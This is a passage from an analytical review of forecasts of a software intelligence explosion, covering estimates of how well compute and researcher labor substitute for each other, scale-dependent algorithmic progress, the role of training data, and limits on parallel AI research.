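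where w is the wage of a researcher and p the price of a unit of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute, the company raises its compute per employee by a factor of 2^σ. That is sixfold if σ is 2.58 and 1.6-fold if σ is 0.7. If σ is 0, the company does not change its mix at all, because extra compute would be useless without extra people. Since compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the period, the companies' purchases should reveal σ.

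Whitfill and Wu assembled 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. DeepMind supplied 11 of them and OpenAI most of the rest, while Anthropic and DeepSeek entered only in 2022 and 2023. The ingredients vary in quality:

- Staff numbers come from the business database PitchBook, which does not separate researchers from other employees.
- Wages come from the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI where these exist, and otherwise from job advertisements, visa records and salary websites.
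- Compute prices are rental rates for the chips that each company probably used that year.
- Research compute is the weakest series. The press had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, so Whitfill and Wu set research compute at a third of training compute for every company in every year.

They then estimated σ in two ways. In the raw-compute version, the input to research is the amount of research compute. In the frontier-experiments version, the input is research compute divided by the training compute of the company's models, which measures how many near-full-size experiments the company can run. They used the second version because an experiment that was informative for GPT-2 may teach researchers little about a model thousands of times larger. If so, a company that uses ten times the compute to train its models also needs ten times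 the research compute to learn as much as before.

The table gives their estimates of σ, with standard errors in brackets:

| Sample or method | Observations | Raw compute | Frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onward | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
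| Compute prices calculated differently | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used to isolate outside changes in pay | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The estimate of 2.58 for raw compute means that labor and compute are strong substitutes. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate of −0.10 for frontier experiments is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labor achieves nothing without extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu also calculated larger standard errors, 0.66 and 0.42, that allow for mistakes in the underlying data. Random error does not explain the gap between the estimates, because even with these larger errors the 95% range for raw compute starts at about 1.3 and the range for frontier experiments ends at about 0.7.

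The two versions give different results because the same trend supports opposite conclusions in them. Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. In the raw-compute version, compute was getting cheaper, so companies were switching to the cheaper input, as we would expect if it could replace labor. In the frontier-experiments version, each experiment was getting more expensive because models grew faster than chip prices fell. Companies paid the higher price anyway, as we would expect if labor could not replace experiments.

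The raw-compute result is also less stable than the main estimate suggests. It drops to 1.49 for the years since 2020, with an error too large to exclude values below 1, and to 0.89 with the other method of calculating prices. Whitfill and Wu describe all their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1. The difference matters less in practice than it might seem, because a σ of 0.89 puts the ceiling above 300.

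### Why the choice of version decides the answer

Whitfill and Wu work out what an explosion would require if AI systems could fully replace human researchers while the number of chips stayed fixed. The condition depends on σ:

- If σ is above 1, the condition is the one in the standard model: r must exceed 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, only labor's share of λ counts. With equal weights, r must exceed 2.
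- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

Whether the acceleration continues therefore depends on r if the raw-compute estimate is right, and measured values of r fall on both sides of 1. Under the frontier-experiments estimate, the need for experimental compute would stop the acceleration whatever the value of r.

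Whitfill and Wu give one reason to prefer the frontier-experiments version. If raw compute were the right measure of the input, adjusting for the size of companies' models should not have changed the estimate, but it changed the estimate greatly. However, model size, chip prices and wages all trended over the same few years, so adjusting for one may distort the estimated effect of the others.

The assumption about research compute is a more serious problem. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of frontier experiments each company can run stays constant for all eleven years. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that this could make the frontier-experiments estimate badly wrong. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of their equation, which helps explain why the equation accounts for 98% of the variation. Once training compute cancels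 out, the estimate of σ reflects only how staff numbers moved with relative prices. Choosing between the versions would require data on how many large experiments each company ran each year, which no company has published.

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, wrote in September 2026 that it is still unclear whether the need for experimental compute grows with training compute.

### What companies spend on experiments

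The data are better on how companies divide their research compute at a single point in time. The 90% figure for experiments at OpenAI, mentioned earlier, comes from Epoch AI, which reconstructed the company's 2024 budget from press reports of documents shown to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, so that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. It combined the two categories because outsiders do not know how OpenAI separates them. Epoch AI estimated that only about $500 million of the resulting $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. The rest paid for synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released, as well as experiments in the narrow sense.

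In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Experiments' share of the actual computation is probably lower than their share of spending, because failed jobs and idle time between jobs tend to make experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

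The Allen Institute for AI measured its own compute use while developing Olmo 3, a family of open language models. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) report in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* that experiments, failed runs and other development work took 82.2% of the 8.34 million chip-hours used for training and development. The share was 68.5% for the main training phase and above 91% for every later stage. For an earlier family of models, development had taken only about half.

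That increase casts further doubt on the constant ratio in Whitfill and Wu's data. If frontier companies' development share also rose over the decade, the number of large experiments they could run was not constant, and the frontier-experiments estimate is unreliable. An error only in the level of the ratio would not be a problem, because it would just shift the constant in their equation.

A large share of spending on experiments does not show that the elasticity of substitution (σ) is low. Cunningham and colleagues show that, for a company that minimizes its costs, an input's share of the research budget equals the percentage by which research effort rises when the company adds 1% more of that input. That share measures the value of a little more compute today, while σ measures how that value changes when one input becomes far more plentiful than the other. The relevant share is also compute's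 share of the whole research budget, including salaries, not experiments' share of the compute budget.

Spending does affect the height of the ceiling, if one exists. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went to researchers' salaries. If compute accounts for the other two thirds, its weight in the CES formula should be two thirds instead of one half. The ceiling then falls from 5 to 2.6 at a σ of 0.7, and from 32 to 7.6 at a σ of 0.83. Even at a σ of 1, where there is no ceiling, 900 times the labor raises effort about tenfold instead of 30-fold, and an explosion requires an r above 3 instead of 2. Equal weights, which Davidson uses throughout, therefore favor his side.

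Rapid growth in compute spending is just as ambiguous. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. A company might increase its spending this way because nothing can replace experiments, or because compute has become a cheap alternative to hiring.

### Davidson's replies

Davidson gives several reasons why estimates from manufacturing should carry little weight. In the factories that economists study, the ratio of labor to capital varies by a factor of about two, while in a software intelligence explosion labor would grow by several orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not the effect of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good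 as its best one instead of its median one. The median estimate was six times faster.

Short-run estimates may also be too low, because firms need time to reorganize around an input that suddenly becomes abundant. Estimates over longer periods are closer to 1. Davidson expects fast-thinking AI systems to reorganize research in days or weeks.

His most important reply builds on his and Eth's earlier point that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Research effort then doubles whatever σ is, and the condition for an explosion is again that r exceeds 1.

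Skeptics answer that companies use better software to train better models, and that the experiments they need grow along with those models. In the frontier-experiments version, efficiency gains cancel out because they increase effective compute for experiments and the effective size of the frontier model by the same factor. Davidson replies that this argument implies algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past decade. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell, yet progress did not slow. However, the number a leading company could run need not have fallen. A company that spends a hundred times as much on both its largest run and its experiments can still run as many near-frontier experiments as before.

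### Smaller and better-chosen experiments

If researchers could learn as much from small runs as from large ones, the shortage of large experiments would not matter. A team that could draw the same conclusions from runs a tenth the size could do ten times as many, which would raise a ceiling from 5 to 50. But a single improvement of this kind only raises the ceiling. For progress to keep accelerating, automated researchers would have to continually get better at using small models to predict large ones.

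The evidence on small experiments is mixed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites Peter Barnett's investigation of the algorithmic innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He found that researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. A frontier company has many thousands of such chips, so automated researchers could test a great many such ideas.

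However, this count treats every innovation as equally important. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, reported in 2025 that the improvements that help most at large scale take the most compute to find and validate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) raises the possibility that many algorithmic gains appear only when training compute grows. Both claims are compatible with Barnett's finding, because small experiments might produce a steady supply of modest improvements while the few that matter most still need large runs.

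Davidson also counts on automated researchers to choose and design their experiments better. *MLS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems on machine learning research, includes an experiment on this skill. Five AI agents each received a fixed compute budget to divide among experiments of different sizes. They generally performed worse than in simpler setups that gave them fewer choices. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of its budget, while Claude Opus 4.6 used much more and did worse. Models available in early 2026 were therefore poor at this part of research. Davidson's argument concerns systems that by definition match the best human researchers, so the result is better evidence of how far away those systems are than of what they could do.

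### Is a low ceiling believable?

Davidson also argues that a low σ implies an implausibly low ceiling on how much extra labor can speed up software progress. With a ceiling of 5, trillions of perfect researchers using all of today's chips could speed it up at most fivefold. He thinks a ceiling below 10 is implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because abundant labor could optimize every part of the software, find much better ideas and pursue approaches that need few experiments. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent opportunities. This argument rests on Davidson's judgment and his conversations with AI researchers, and he acknowledges that a skeptic could simply accept a low ceiling.

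Other critics have tested the formula against the past. By one estimate, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and the labor devoted to frontier research by three or four. If σ is 0.7 and both inputs matter equally today, compute would have been so scarce in 2012 that doubling the number of researchers would have raised research effort by only about 1% or less. This is hard to reconcile with how eagerly companies were already hiring researchers. A σ below 1 also implies that compute's share of research budgets should shrink as compute gets cheaper, but its share has grown.

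These calculations are a strong argument against a low σ for raw compute, which agrees with Whitfill and Wu's raw-compute estimate. They are a much weaker argument against a low σ in the frontier-experiments version, because the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run has changed far less than its raw compute. A low σ in that version therefore doesn't imply that researchers in 2012 were almost useless. The growth in model size also explains why companies had to keep spending more on compute even as chips got cheaper.

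The critics also ask why better thinking should stop helping just above the level of today's researchers. They argue that if much slower and weaker researchers would make a company's progress several times slower, much faster and better ones should speed it up by a similar factor. Skeptics can answer that companies hire people and buy chips until neither input is idle, so both are valuable now, and either could become the bottleneck if the other suddenly grew 900-fold.

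Davidson concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, the bottleneck would have little effect early on but could stop an explosion after several orders of magnitude of progress. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. Davidson and Epoch AI disagree less than the debate suggests, and he is unsure whether their conclusions differ. The argument leaves aside how long each experiment takes and how many can usefully run in parallel, which could limit progress even if chips were plentiful.

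### Experiments that could measure σ

Without a usable estimate, forecasters have chosen their own assumptions, which can determine their results. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experimental compute as the only effective input to algorithmic progress, an assumption that rules out a software intelligence explosion. Davidson and Houlden set σ to 1 in their simulations. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses values from 0 to 0.83, but these describe substitution between research tasks, and his model omits the experimental bottleneck.

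Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that further statistical work on historical data would add little and that researchers should run experiments instead. They proposed giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each one discovers. Random assignment would remove the main weakness of the historical data, in which budgets, prices and model sizes changed together. They also proposed testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, which would help settle whether research needs experiments at frontier scale.

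Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomizing labor as well as compute. They note that this would be expensive and offer two cheaper options. Companies could vary the amount of AI labor instead of human labor, or ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey would be easy to run, but its answers would have to be extremely precise. Suppose managers agree that doubling both researchers and compute would double the pace, and that the two matter equally. Doubling the researchers alone would then raise the pace by 33% if σ is 0.5, by 38% if it is 0.7, by 40% if it is 0.83 and by 41% if it is 1. No manager could tell these cases apart, even though adding researchers could at most double the pace if σ is 0.5 and could raise it without limit if σ is 1. The differences become clear only when labor changes by a much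 larger factor, and an experiment that does this is impractical with people but increasingly feasible with AI agents.

Such an experiment could measure how much abundant labor makes up for scarce compute at the scale of the models tested. Ho and Whitfill caution that measuring this for frontier models would require enough chips for a frontier training run, which only a few companies have.

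## Gundlach and colleagues' experiments on whether better algorithms need more training compute

Experimental compute limits how fast researchers can find better algorithms, and training compute may limit how much a company gains from the algorithms it already has. Even if automated researchers could invent algorithms without running any experiments, a company would need more chips to gain much from algorithms that help only in models too large for its current chips to train. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested whether the gains from past algorithmic progress depended on training larger models.

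### Transformers and LSTMs

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, from data on hundreds of language models, that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Few of the changes researchers made in those years look big enough to explain such a gain. Gundlach and colleagues therefore trained small models with and without particular changes, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A change that halves the compute needed counts as a twofold gain.

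Most of the changes gave less than a twofold gain, and their effects overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but a model that combined all the changes improved only 7.9-fold.

The team then tested whether the gains grow with scale. They trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. LSTMs are an older design that processes text one word at a time. Transformers replaced them after 2017 and underlie today's language models. In the first version of the paper, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations of training compute and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. The revised version gives 7.9 and 29 at nearly the same amounts of compute.

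The advantage grows because the two designs improve at different rates. For both, loss falls with training compute T according to a power law:

loss − 1.9 = k·T^(−α)

Here k is a constant and 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The exponent α is 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a Transformer trained with compute T, an LSTM needs compute proportional to T^(0.093/0.067), or about T^1.39. The Transformer's compute advantage is therefore proportional to T^0.39, so it grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in training compute. When the team removed four later improvements to recreate a 2017-style Transformer, the exponent fell only slightly, to 0.089.

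Extending these curves to the scale of real models gives very large gains. In the first version of the paper, the total gain over LSTMs exceeds 20,000-fold at 10^23 operations. The revised version estimates 3,360-fold at 1.3×10^22 operations, its figure for a notable model in 2023. That total is the product of three parts:

- The switch from LSTMs to Transformers contributes 352-fold.
- A better split of compute between model size and training data contributes 3.7-fold. Under a recipe from 2020, named after Jared Kaplan, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times the data. Under the Chinchilla recipe of 2022, both grow about 3.2-fold.
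- All the other changes together contribute 2.6-fold.

The switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla recipe account for 88% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, and the benefit of both grows with compute. Progress that looked like a steady series of discoveries may therefore have come mostly from these two, whose benefits grew each year because companies trained larger models.

The measured rate of progress depends on the baseline used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of models that all use the same modern design but increasing amounts of compute. These models become 63% more efficient each year compared with LSTMs, but no more efficient compared with ordinary Transformers.

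The relevant rate for a software intelligence explosion is how fast algorithms would have improved if training compute had stayed the same. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) estimates this using figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold with growing compute, doubling about every seven months. At a constant 10^18 operations, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain would have come from the Transformer, so without an invention of that importance, progress at constant compute would have been far slower.

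### How much the extrapolation can bear

The Transformer runs stopped at 10^18 operations and the LSTM runs below 10^17. An estimate for 10^23 therefore extends the measured trend by at least five orders of magnitude, so a small error in the slope can greatly change the result. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by varying the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction. The total gain for 2023 ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold when they held the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, and from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold when they held the constant k fixed instead. The Transformer and the Chinchilla recipe accounted for most of the gain in every case, so the breakdown of the gain is more reliable than the total.

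The LSTM's slope is also uncertain because a model's performance depends heavily on its settings. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but few tried to scale LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The final experiments took only three days on eight Nvidia V100 chips. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from the Chinchilla recipe from published formulas instead of measuring it, and they do not know which developers had followed the older recipe. The evidence that the largest advances depend on scale therefore comes mainly from one measured case.

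Other advances may depend on scale too. The 2.6-fold remainder includes a constant twofold gain for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. Forethought cites two studies that found larger gains, one sevenfold at 10^22 operations and the other 20-fold at 10^20, and in both the gain grew with compute. A model must solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes, so reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers probably depends on scale as well, though nobody has measured how strongly.

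A team at the University of Chicago's XLab reached a similar conclusion by reviewing the history of several model families, including GPT, Llama and DeepSeek. The team sorted advances into those that help at every scale and those that help only with a lot of compute (Josephson 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*). One example of the second kind is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. It brought little benefit when researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it on small models, but became valuable as models grew.

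The XLab team also tested some of the advances on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three advances that help at every scale gave a combined 3.5-fold gain. Published estimates for the largest compute-dependent advances range from 10-fold to 50-fold or more, and Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative historical gain to such advances. This evidence adds less independent support than it seems to, because nearly all the compute-dependent advances the team found were the Transformer and its derivatives. The team also classified advances largely from published accounts, without testing each one at several scales.

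Josephson's example of DeepSeek-V3 supports both sides of the argument. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips, so a company short of chips can gain a great deal from better algorithms. But according to Josephson, the most important of DeepSeek's algorithms work best at large scale.

### How progress stalls when training compute stops growing

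Economists usually treat AI capabilities C as the product of software efficiency A and training compute T, so doubling either one doubles C. Cunningham and colleagues propose an extreme alternative in which algorithms help only up to a limit set by compute:

C = min(A, T)·T

The table compares the two formulas in arbitrary units.

| Training compute T | Software efficiency A | C = A·T | C = min(A, T)·T |
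|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 400 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

With T fixed at 10, better algorithms raise capabilities until A reaches 10. After that, even a hundredfold improvement in algorithms does not raise them further. The feedback loop stops then too, because automated researchers become more capable only when C rises. It stops even if r, the returns to research, is high and the researchers find new ideas easily.

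The unused algorithms would become useful as compute grew. Once A is far above T, doubling compute quadruples capabilities, because each model is larger and can also use algorithms that earlier models could not. If a loop stalled for lack of chips, the algorithms it had already found could therefore make the next expansion of data centers unusually productive.

Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to doubt this limit. Companies may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to train large models. They had little reason to look for algorithms that make the most of a fixed amount of compute. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips might look for them, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. But Ho's essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), argues that large gains at constant compute are probably hard to find, since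 otherwise researchers would already have found them. That argument depends on how hard companies have looked, and they have put most of their money into growth.

Forethought adds that scale dependence makes past experience less reliable as a guide in both directions. If each new scale of training makes a new set of algorithms possible, an explosion that began with much larger models than today's might produce many more improvements than past experience suggests.

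### Better data as the explanation

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of web text, so their experiments could not detect gains from better data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that such gains explain much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes most of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks that people test. He notes that two suppliers of training data, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion. He says he is arguing from experience without detailed evidence, and he proposes testing the claim by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute.

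Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran much the same test. They combined public model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, trained models with up to 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold. These gains overlapped, as in the MIT experiments. Upgrading both together improved efficiency by 57% a year, or about 15-fold over six years, while multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold.

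These results are compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' findings. Patel and Han's oldest recipe, GPT-2, was already a Transformer, so their comparison leaves out the largest advance in the MIT study. Their models were also small, and data quality may matter less in large models, which have enough capacity to learn from almost all text rather than only the best. Forethought cites a study that found that filtering data helps at low compute but hurts with enough compute.

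If data explains much of past progress, automated research could run into a new bottleneck or escape an old one. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han compared were selected from the same web crawl, and a company can improve a finite stock of text only so far by selecting from it more carefully. Reinforcement learning needs another kind of data, including worked examples by experts and practice environments such as copies of websites. Millidge expects that covering every human skill this way would be slow and extremely expensive, so he now expects human-level AI somewhat later than he did before.

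However, Greenblatt pointed out to Patel and Han that much of the past work on datasets consisted of trying a change, training a model and checking the result, which automated researchers could do. Cunningham and colleagues think producing data may be easier to automate for later training stages than for the main phase, since AI systems could help design the practice environments. This would help most in fields such as coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Better data would ease the shortage of training compute, but each trial would still use experimental compute.

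Some gains from data depend on large models less directly, through distillation, in which a small model is trained on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities while using 3% of its training compute. Conventional estimates count this as a large rise in efficiency because they leave out the compute for the larger model. Distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities, but it does not give a company a better model than the best one it has already trained.

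### How fast software improves, and Ho's assessment

Scale and data both affect how we should read estimates of the rate of software progress. Ho collected estimates from two studies he led, from Scher, and from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, who wrote the forecast under compute slowdowns mentioned earlier. The table adds Ho's own guess and the rates from the two experimental studies.

| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year | Uncertainty |
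|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, 2026 | small models, 2019 to 2025 | 1.6-fold | 1.5 to 1.65 (one standard deviation) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, revised | main training phase, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1-fold | see the ranges above |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | main training phase | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | mostly the main phase | 3-fold | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | mostly the main phase | 6-fold | 2 to 50 (95%, across model families) |
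| Scher, 2025 | mostly the main phase | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Ho's guess, 2026 | all training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

The efficiency estimates that Ho collected are based on models that companies happened to release, often with guesses about their training compute. His 2024 study also assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time. Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high. Agreement between estimates is not always reassuring either. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three well-known figures of about threefold or fourfold a year describe different things, one of which is the falling cost of running models.

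Ho guesses that efficiency improves tenfold a year, but he finds that rate hard to explain. It implies that DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, although the two designs are not very different. He thinks better data and scale-dependent algorithms both contributed, but he is not sure that they explain the whole gain.

The guess has two opposite effects on r. Cunningham and colleagues' r of about 1 assumes threefold yearly growth in software efficiency. If efficiency grows tenfold instead, and research inputs still grow threefold, r is ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1. But part of the measured progress came from training larger models and would disappear at constant compute. If all software progress slowed as much as Forethought calculated, from a doubling every seven months to one every 13, r would fall back to about 1.1. This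 is only a rough illustration, since the slowdown comes from the main training phase at one small scale. Still, it shows that the two corrections are of similar size and could leave r close to the threshold.

Ho concludes that a software intelligence explosion is less likely than he used to think, but he still gives about a 15% chance to five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year. That is within the 10% to 40% range, quoted earlier, that Davidson, a proponent, gave for a similar event.

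Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale dependence makes an explosion less likely but thinks the effect is small. He believes AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months. Comparing a new recipe with one from last quarter leaves out most of the growing advantage that both have over LSTMs, so the companies' figures should be only slightly too high. This is a good reply where forecasters use such figures, but it does not apply to estimates of r from long public records. Companies have not published the measurements that would show whether Davidson is right, and he asks them to do so.

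### Anthropic's evidence from 2026

The most direct challenge to the training-compute bottleneck comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 work behind the older recipe for dividing compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. He disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

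This counts against the view that each advance requires a much larger training run. Ho observed in February that capabilities had improved over the previous year with little growth in training compute, and he thought better data was the more likely explanation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the speedup starting in April 2024, around when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. If software had already reached the limit in Cunningham and colleagues' extreme formula, capabilities could not have risen like this without more training compute.

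But the models may not have reached that limit yet. A run of 10^26 operations is 100 million times the size of the largest run in the MIT experiments, so Claude can benefit from algorithms that work only at large scale. Kaplan attributes most progress to algorithms, but that doesn't show whether the progress depended on more compute. When an algorithm's benefit grows with compute, the usual accounting credits the whole benefit to the algorithm, even though the company would have gained much less without the larger run.

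The disclosure also doesn't cover every model. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more than 10^26 operations. Testing whether capabilities rose while training compute stayed flat would require the compute figure for each successive model, and Anthropic has given only an upper bound for most of them.

Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A company can need a vast number of chips to discover how to train a model, even if the training itself takes only moderate compute, and Anthropic's supply of chips kept growing while its algorithms improved. His statement therefore considerably weakens the argument from training compute but barely affects the argument from experimental compute. It gives skeptics less reason to expect that automated researchers would run out of useful algorithms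 at today's scale, but no reason to think the researchers could find those algorithms without experiments.

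## Limits on parallel research and on the length of each training cycle

Automated researchers with plenty of chips could still run short of time. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million top researchers once AI systems can do expert research at today's running costs. They divided the roughly 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) the company can generate each day by the about half a million a model uses on a task that takes a person one working day.

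A million AI researchers would do less than a million times the useful work of one. Copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas, and rediscovering an algorithm adds nothing. Researchers often cannot plan one experiment until they know the result of another, and adding researchers does not make a training run finish sooner.

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, describes the effect of steps that must happen in order. If N workers can divide a share p of the work among themselves, the whole job speeds up by

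1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

If workers can divide 95% of the work among themselves, ten finish 6.9 times as fast as one, 900 finish 19.6 times as fast, and a million finish just under 20 times as fast. AI researchers would also think faster than people (Davidson and Houlden assume 30 times as fast), which would shorten chains of reasoning but not training runs, whose length depends on the chips and the algorithm.

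### Trammell's limit on useful researchers

The standard model allows for duplicated research through the exponent λ, but each doubling of the workforce still speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large the workforce already is. With enough researchers, progress could therefore go at any speed. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that this is implausible. Trammell's example is a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

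He adds a variable to the model, parallelization technology, which covers the tools and methods for dividing research, coordinating it and combining the results. One example would be an accurate simulator of the assembly line that let engineers test many changes at once. Another is Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents. Progress depends on the amount of research labor and equipment or the amount that this technology can put to use, whichever is smaller.

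Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually kept up with the number of researchers, so historical data are little help in finding the limit on parallel research. An estimate of r, the returns to research, can still rule out an explosion if it is below 1. If r is above 1, the outcome also depends on how fast parallelization technology improves after automation. If it keeps pace with the research workforce, the explosion happens as in the standard model. If it lags somewhat, the explosion is slower. If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

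Trammell gives no figure for the delay and says there might not be one. The standard model allows a rough calculation. Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.4, so that r is 2, the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months, and the limit begins to bind at full automation:

| Rise in the number of useful researchers with each doubling of efficiency | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time to a roughly 1,000-fold gain | Total time of all doublings |
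|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (no limit on parallel work) | 0.76 | 1.9 years | 2.1 years |
| 1.68-fold | 0.87 | 2.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 1.41-fold | 1.00 | 5.0 years | no limit |
| 1.19-fold | 1.15 | 10.1 years | no limit |

A modest lag causes a one-year delay, and a larger one stops the acceleration altogether, even though an r of 2 is well above the usual threshold.

Several things could loosen the limit. Faster chips would shorten experiments, and better tools would help agents share results and avoid repeating one another's work. Trammell expects a large one-time improvement when machines replace human researchers, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and don't need years of training. He also points out that companies could make each AI researcher more intelligent instead of adding more of them, or train them to think differently from one another. He suggests that a hundred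 Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Some forecasts depend heavily on how well research can be divided among parallel workers. Chan and colleagues average published estimates for three fields of AI, get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and calculate that fully automated research would speed up tenfold in about a year and a half if nothing else held it back. A λ above 1 means that doubling the workforce more than doubles the pace of research, whereas duplicated work would make the pace less than double. If both exponents were half as large, r would still be about 1.4, but the tenfold speed-up would take more than two and a half years. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such models may fail for extremely large workforces, because economists have tested them only against growth of a few percent a year.

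### What larger teams of agents achieve

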